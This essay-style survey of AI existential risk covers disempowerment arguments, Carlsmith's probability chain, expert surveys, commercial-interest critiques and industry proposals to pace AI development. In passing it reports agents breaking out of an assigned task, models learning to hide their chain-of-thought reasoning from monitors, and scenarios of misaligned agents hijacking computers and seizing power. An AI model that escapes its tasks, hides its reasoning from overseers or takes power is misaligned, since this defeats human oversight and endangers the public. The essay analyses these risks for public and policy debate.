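The argument doesn't require any AI to disobey. Oil-rich states offer some support for steps 1 and 4, since rulers with oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and many of these rulers give their citizens little say in government. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a state has another source of income. Norway still needed its people to run the country, though.

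Critics doubt that handing work to AI means handing it power. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists several objections to an earlier form of the argument. One is that people don't generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them at some task. Another is that companies are more competent than any individual, yet customers keep some control by choosing between them, and AI systems could compete for users in the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions may keep the right to overrule them, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

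Pensioners show that people can keep political influence without being economically useful. They do little paid work, but in many democracies they are among the most powerful groups of voters. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners rely on a state whose police, soldiers and officials are human, and that these people have parents and expect to grow old. If AI did those jobs too, a government that ignored an election result would need far fewer people to go along with it.

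Another objection is that people with loyal AI advisers would foresee the danger and act together to prevent it. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit replied that proposed solutions often move the hard part of the problem elsewhere. If the state is supposed to correct the economy, for instance, something has to keep the state responsive to people. Loyal advice also doesn't remove competition. A company director may know that replacing the whole staff with AI is bad for society and still do it because rival companies will.

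The reply shows that good advice may not be enough, but it doesn't show that coordination would fail. Competing companies once had reason to employ children, and governments stopped most of them by applying the same law to all of them. Steps 1 to 3 describe pressures that already exist to some degree. Step 6 is much more speculative, because it requires every method of correction to fail, including elections held while people still had most of their power.

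### Weaker checks on the powerful

Disempowerment could also be quick and deliberate. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check each other's power only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. A group with secret access to a much better AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers or find weaknesses in rival institutions. Other states might threaten or attack a country that seemed about to gain a decisive lead, so the prospect of an intelligence explosion could cause a war before anyone knew whether the explosion would happen.

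In this scenario, the more reliably AI obeys, the more useful it is to someone seizing power. Good alignment would reduce the danger from premise 3 but could increase the danger of a power grab, unless the systems also refused unlawful orders. Attempts to control AI carry a similar risk. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow down every AI company except the one it favours.

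They also give reasons for doubt. Rivals may soon obtain similar systems, which would restore some of the balance. AI may become superhuman at narrow skills such as mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give institutions time to prepare. Courts, legislatures and citizens' groups could use AI to detect abuses they would otherwise miss. These safeguards are strongest when many people have access to good AI, but wide access also makes it easier for criminals to misuse it, so a government can't maximise protection against both abuses and criminal misuse at once.

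### Which harms people could reverse

A harm is reversible if repair is possible and the people who want it have the power to carry it out. Most financial and technical failures meet both conditions as long as people remain in control:

| Harm | If people control the AI | If an AI is outside control |
|---|---|---|
| Market crash | Hours to years, depending on whether banks also fail | Markets may have to stay closed until people remove the AI |
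| Failed infrastructure | Days or weeks with good backups, longer if equipment is damaged | Repairs may not last while attacks continue |
| Mass unemployment | Years, with taxation and support | People may be unable to redirect the economy |
| Faulty official decisions | Governments can repay money but can't undo every personal loss | Officials may be unable to trust their records |
| Concentrated power | Difficult, and perhaps impossible if the rulers no longer need public cooperation | Possibly permanent |

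Societies have often recovered from shocks faster than people feared. American unemployment reached almost 15 per cent in April 2020 and was below 4 per cent again by the end of 2021. But employers were mostly rehiring people for work that still existed, and recovery was much slower where the work had disappeared. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American towns hit by Chinese imports still had fewer people in work in 2019, almost a decade after the shock levelled off.

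Those recoveries also depended on human labour remaining valuable. Companies rehired workers because they needed them, and governments supported the unemployed partly because they could vote and would pay taxes again. An AI that could do nearly every job would weaken these incentives, so past recoveries are a better guide to how economies would recover from a crash or a cyberattack than from full automation.

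Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost both its influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. They note that this could happen while people remained alive and even prosperous. It could therefore be harder to notice than a financial crash, and people living comfortably might see little reason to resist it while they still could.

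## How probable a catastrophe is, and whether the warnings are overstated

Published estimates of the probability of a permanent loss of control range from well under 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent, although the people who give them have mostly read the same arguments. Critics say that many of the loudest warnings come from companies with products to sell.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to calculate the risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He listed six conditions for a catastrophe by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming in each case that the earlier ones had come true:

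| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outdoes the best people at skills that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
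| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the conditions mentions self-improvement, so Carlsmith's argument could succeed even if premise 2 failed.

The result is sensitive to small changes. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points gives 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives just under 2 per cent. Few people could tell whether 40 or 50 per cent better describes their view of a single step, so the method can't separate a 2 per cent risk from a 12 per cent one.

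In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Anyone who fills in the table today could reach a similar figure without changing their mind about alignment, because the last four conditions multiply to about 10 per cent if the first two are treated as certain. The first two are not quite certain, since the evidence that AI can outdo the best people is strong for short written arguments and growing for computer intrusion, but thin for business or military strategy.

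### Long chains and separate routes

Yudkowsky thinks this way of calculating gives answers that are too low, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance at each and multiplied these to get about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who clears three hurdles has shown he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fourth should go up.

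The same effect can be large for AI. Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, with even odds, and that a catastrophe needs four things to go wrong. Each has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong if alignment is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Averaged over the two cases, each has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6 per cent. The right answer is about 33 per cent, because the failures tend to happen together when alignment is hard.

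Carlsmith formally avoided this mistake, because each of his figures assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But it is hard to estimate a probability on that assumption. For his fifth figure, he had to imagine a world where AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage. That damage would show that the safeguards had failed, but it would also frighten governments into acting, so it isn't obvious which way the estimate should move.

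A chain also covers only one route to disaster. If three independent routes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

If the chance of an AI takeover is 5 per cent, of people using AI to seize power 3 per cent, and of gradual disempowerment 2 per cent, the chance of at least one is about 9.7 per cent, assuming the three are independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance is lower and could be as low as 5 per cent.

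Luuk describes a fast catastrophe as a chain of six conditions that an AI could meet in three ways. Something able to cause a catastrophe might already exist behind weak access controls. The AI might need only digital knowledge, which it could gather quickly. Or it might have to invent new physical technology, though Luuk thinks slow experiments would prevent it from doing this fast. A sceptic who shows that an AI couldn't quickly build advanced weapons therefore rules out only one of the three.

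Soares goes further and argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. But listing many routes to catastrophe can bias an estimate of its probability upwards, just as breaking it into a chain of necessary steps can bias the estimate downwards. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in the 1990s that people gave a higher total probability to death from natural causes when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. Similarly, anyone who imagines twenty ways for AI to go wrong and gives each a token 2 per cent will arrive at a high overall estimate.

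### Whether the numbers are more than guesses

People in the field call their personal estimate of the probability of doom their p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, says 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk about 20 per cent, Dario Amodei 10 to 25 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20 per cent. Yann LeCun gives no figure but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on the methods behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried.

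Some of these figures cover only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, and their time limits differ too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). He also considers the risk from present models low. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the conditional claim that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Someone could accept that claim and still have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop anyone from building one.

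Hinton himself says that anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe is "just making a wild guess". In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that such estimates were too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion.

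Describing a risk without numbers also causes problems, because people interpret the words differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who ran their office, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as saying in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers could take that to mean 2 per cent or 40. Numbers at least make such disagreement visible, which is useful as long as nobody treats the difference between 10 and 15 per cent as a finding.

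### Surveys and a forecasting tournament

In the October 2023 survey that also produced dates for full automation, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. This was about 15 per cent of those they contacted. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a four-month tournament with 169 people. Of these, 89 were "superforecasters", who have an excellent record at predicting world events, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular risks. The two projects asked different questions:

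| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
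| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |

The AI researchers gave a higher probability to a disaster caused by loss of control than to a disaster caused by AI in any way, although the second includes the first and so must be at least as likely. Grace and colleagues put the two questions to different people, so no one contradicted themselves. As with the dates for automation, the wording affected the answers, probably because mentioning a lack of control makes a disaster easier to imagine. About 68 per cent of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. People who were already worried may also have been more willing to answer.

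In the tournament, the specialists thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Each side had a plausible explanation for why the other was wrong. People who already fear AI are more likely to become specialists in its dangers. Superforecasters have earned their reputations on questions about elections and wars, where expecting little change is usually right.

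By 2025 the institute could check some of the shorter-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. On four tests of AI's abilities, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. For example, the superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the specialists at 8.6 per cent. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long-term danger. The results are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' view of how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to distrust their view of what would happen next, because an AI's abilities do not settle whether it will kill people.

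The institute also had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't discuss the risk for weeks. Afterwards, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in five or more, and the sceptics put it at about one in a thousand. The two groups were much closer on the chance of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, so much of their disagreement was about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause them. The recent acceleration of AI is therefore more relevant to that disagreement than further philosophical argument.

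More recent surveys have asked about particular beliefs. In one published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general AI. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unworried because they haven't studied the argument, or they may have skipped it because it seemed far-fetched.

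### Interviews with laboratory staff and academics

The same researcher and two colleagues later interviewed 25 people about self-improvement, in August and September 2025, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

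Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, such as limits on compute. At least 11 must therefore have seen a grave risk in automated research while doubting that it would lead to explosive growth. Their most common worries were that automation would amplify every other danger from AI, and that society would adapt too slowly.

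Academics were generally more sceptical of explosive growth than laboratory staff. A student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics treat scepticism as a sign of knowledge. Laboratory staff said they had seen confident objections fail repeatedly, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss the danger. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and some sceptics pointed out that the companies need to impress investors.

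The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations or contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which probably produced a more worried group, although they deliberately looked for dissenters. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories, which is questionable because its maker is involved in the dispute. The interviews are more useful for understanding why people disagree. They took place a year before the incidents and measurements of 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

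### The charge of commercial self-interest

Many critics think the warnings are really a way to promote AI, since a technology powerful enough to end the world must be a very good product. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a milder version of this charge against Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and speaking of a $30 trillion market while Amodei called for caution. In Karpf's view, Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and his proposals would all benefit Anthropic.

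LeCun is also suspicious of the companies, but his criticism doesn't fit well with the idea that fear helps them sell their products. He calls the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that he worries more about "regulatory capture", in which dominant companies shape the rules so that smaller rivals can't compete. He has a commercial interest too, since his new company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

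Some of the evidence is hard to explain as marketing. Coxon quit his job at Anthropic and left the industry. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he denied that the warnings were a stunt and said that executives tend to sound calmer in the press than in private. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its share offering until 2027, citing safety. The company may also have had less flattering reasons that it did not mention. Forlini notes that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling because they feared that their work could cause serious harm. Their distress shows that they believe the warnings, but they could still be mistaken.

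Turing and Good warned of the danger before AI companies existed, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn of it today, want to stop the industry. The companies' self-interest is therefore a poor reason to reject the argument, which people without a stake in the industry can check for themselves.

The remedies that AI executives propose need examining, because even a sincere executive could write rules that suit his own company without noticing. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn may soon want to join them. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before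 it collapsed.

### Distraction from present harms

Another complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and other researchers on the social effects of AI made this argument in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. They pointed to exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. In an editorial that June, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

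Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present problems, such as bias, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Respondents were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

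The experiments are good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make people worry less about bias. They are weaker evidence about parliaments and research budgets, where time and money are limited. A minister who spends a week preparing for a summit on superintelligence can't spend that week on a faulty benefits system. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, not years of coverage.

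The conflict is smaller where the same measure helps with both problems. A law that made companies report serious incidents would cover a biased hiring program as well as an agent that broke out of a test. Gary Marcus signed the 2023 letter even though he considers extinction unlikely, because he thinks unreliable, poorly regulated AI could do great damage in more ordinary ways. The choice is harder with funding, because money spent studying whether a future AI might deceive its developers does not help someone who has just lost a job or a benefit payment.

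### Predictions that cannot fail

People who predict an AI catastrophe can keep predicting it however well things go. They can treat a model's bad behavior as a warning and say that a well-behaved model may be waiting for a better opportunity. They can also choose a later date when the predicted one passes without a catastrophe. Critics compare this to religious prophecy, and the comparison has some force, because nobody would survive to confirm a prediction of human extinction.

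Yudkowsky often answers with an example from chess. An amateur who plays a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can be confident of losing, so someone might be right about the outcome without being able to describe how it would come about. But people know how amateurs do against grandmasters from countless past games, and there is no such record for humans against a superintelligence.

A better reply is that people can test some of the argument's steps along the way. Carlsmith's fourth condition is a trillion dollars of damage, which would be easy to observe. In 22 of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants discussed milestones or evidence that could change their minds, such as an AI that works alone on a 40-hour task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months of September 2026, a group of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over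 the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He will have been wrong if the best agents are nowhere near this capability by the autumn of 2027.

Sceptics have made testable predictions too. In January 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, models could correctly answer a question about that example. LeCun deserves some credit for making an unusually clear prediction that could be proved wrong. Other sceptical claims are as hard to disprove as the prophecies of catastrophe, such as the claim that whatever a machine has just learned to do was never real intelligence.

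People who fear a catastrophe would be more convincing if they said in advance what evidence would lower their estimates. They might lower them if the share of work done by AI kept rising for two years while progress stayed at its present pace, or if independent readings of models' internal activity showed that good behaviour in tests carried over to real use. Someone who would keep the same estimate in both cases isn't really making a forecast.

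### Borrowing from fiction

LeCun, Marcus and the academics mostly argue about engineering, but a Chinese commentary argues that the fear comes from Western culture. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly "We must not be frightened by Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes", 2026) traces the fear from *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. It attributes the idea of a creation that punishes its maker to Christian beliefs about original sin and the last judgement.

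The commentary offers a Chinese story instead. In the *Liezi*, an ancient Daoist text, a craftsman called Yan Shi shows a king a lifelike mechanical man. The king is furious when it flirts with the royal concubines, but is impressed when Yan Shi takes it apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue. In the traditional text, the king also removes its organs one by one and finds that the machine can't speak without its heart or walk without its kidneys.

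Where an idea comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. People wrote stories about flying long before anyone built an aeroplane. The story of Yan Shi also supports the warnings, because it ends happily only because the maker can take his machine apart and show the king how each piece works, which nobody can yet do with a large neural network. The fear also exists outside the West. Field and colleagues quote a statement from an international meeting of scientists in Beijing that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. But one of their interviewees, a professor from China, said that most people there don't believe in an intelligence explosion, so the commentary may be right that the idea has much less appeal in China.

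Fiction distorts the debate by making some dangers easier to picture than others. A robot army makes a better film than a slow loss of human influence through company budgets, and readers who find the robots silly may dismiss the whole subject. Stories in training data can also affect the AI systems themselves, as the earlier experiments showed, but developers can correct for that.

### What people inside the companies ask for

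On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay calling for extreme caution. He strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he explains why he doubts that anyone is ready for it.

Developers have two main ways to make a model behave well, and he finds a weakness in each. They can reward good behaviour during training, but the model may not carry that behaviour over to situations unlike those it was trained on. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking out of their assigned task in other ways. This doesn't fit LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked. Developers can also train a model on examples of good character, but if they then train it hard enough to reach difficult goals, it may learn to compromise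 its principles to reach them.

OpenAI therefore relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. The reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and that supervision could teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing anything down.

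He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In the same essay, he says OpenAI is concentrating its research on self-improvement because this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Kahn points out that, on the same weekend, OpenAI published its figures on how much AI was speeding up its research.

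Huxiu's commentary finds this contradictory. The writer asks how OpenAI can trust an automated researcher to solve the problem if it can't understand its own models. The writer also doubts the plan for OpenAI to stay ahead while everyone slows down, since only the staying ahead is likely to happen. Pachocki answers that defenders will need powerful, well-aligned AI to protect computer systems from dangerous AI, though he says this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. The argument for defence is reasonable, but any company could use it to justify developing AI at almost any speed.

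His view isn't unusual among the people who build these systems. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, stresses that the signatories want governments to have the means to slow AI progress before they are needed, and are not calling for a pause. Hinton and Bengio had gone further in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. They signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

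In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause AI development if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Verification matters because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. An agreement would also have to state what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it argues that this would mainly change which company is in front.

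Amodei went further in September. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. By November he wanted legislated speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, but he still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards, which Amodei hopes other companies will copy, are still "woefully inadequate".

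American companies would struggle to gain that much time alone. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, so the lead would last seven months if the American laboratories stopped and the Chinese ones kept going at full speed, or fourteen if the Americans went at half speed. A longer slowdown needs Chinese cooperation or a wider lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which gives some support to the complaint in Huxiu that the proposed brake would mainly slow one side.

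According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei notes, however, that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and has backed measures similar to his embedded evaluators.

### Expected loss and the cost of delay

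People who disagree about the probability of a disaster may still agree on what to do about it. Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing their houses will burn down. By the same reasoning, a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it, because it is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths.

The argument is sound but easy to abuse. If the loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it can seem to outweigh every ordinary concern, and anyone can invent one. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed thief who promises his victim an enormous reward for his wallet. The argument can also justify opposite policies. One government may conclude that it has to stop AI, and another that it has to build AI first because a rival's dangerous AI would be just as catastrophic.

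To choose between policies, a government has to know how much each would reduce the risk. A policy is worthwhile if

reduction in probability × size of the loss > cost of the policy

Delay can also do harm by postponing medical cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion).

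If the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent is right, a year's delay would therefore have to remove about a fifth of the danger to be worthwhile, compared with only a fortieth if the specialists' 3 per cent is right. People who accept either figure might support a delay that researchers used well, but they should not support one that merely let a less careful developer catch up, since that could increase the risk. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would favour delay. It also assumes that AI will save many lives, which is uncertain.

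### Preparation and resilience

Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, recommend preparing for an intelligence explosion without assuming that one will happen. They say governments should prioritize finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and limit the process, and getting ready to adapt if it speeds up anyway.

For the first, they suggest regular reports to governments and possibly inspectors inside the companies, as American nuclear power stations have. For the second, they suggest safety requirements that companies must meet before continuing, ways to pause particular work in a data centre, and ways to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. The third includes emergency plans and access to capable AI for citizens' groups. Much of this has to be in place beforehand, because an intelligence explosion could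 move faster than normal lawmaking.

Fixed limits are the most disputed part. The people Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies. An exact threshold, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. One participant warned that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Almost all the interviewees favoured making companies disclose more.

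Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. They favour resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from any source. They would strengthen cyber defences and public institutions, protect whistleblowers, and keep AI widely available so that society doesn't depend on a few companies. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

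Resilience is a good policy for harms that people can recover from, but it can't help after an irreversible loss. Wide access would also be a serious mistake if the worried side is right about what a misaligned system could do. A government can't satisfy both camps on these policies, but they have much less reason to disagree about disclosure, which would help show which of them is right. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess part of that split.
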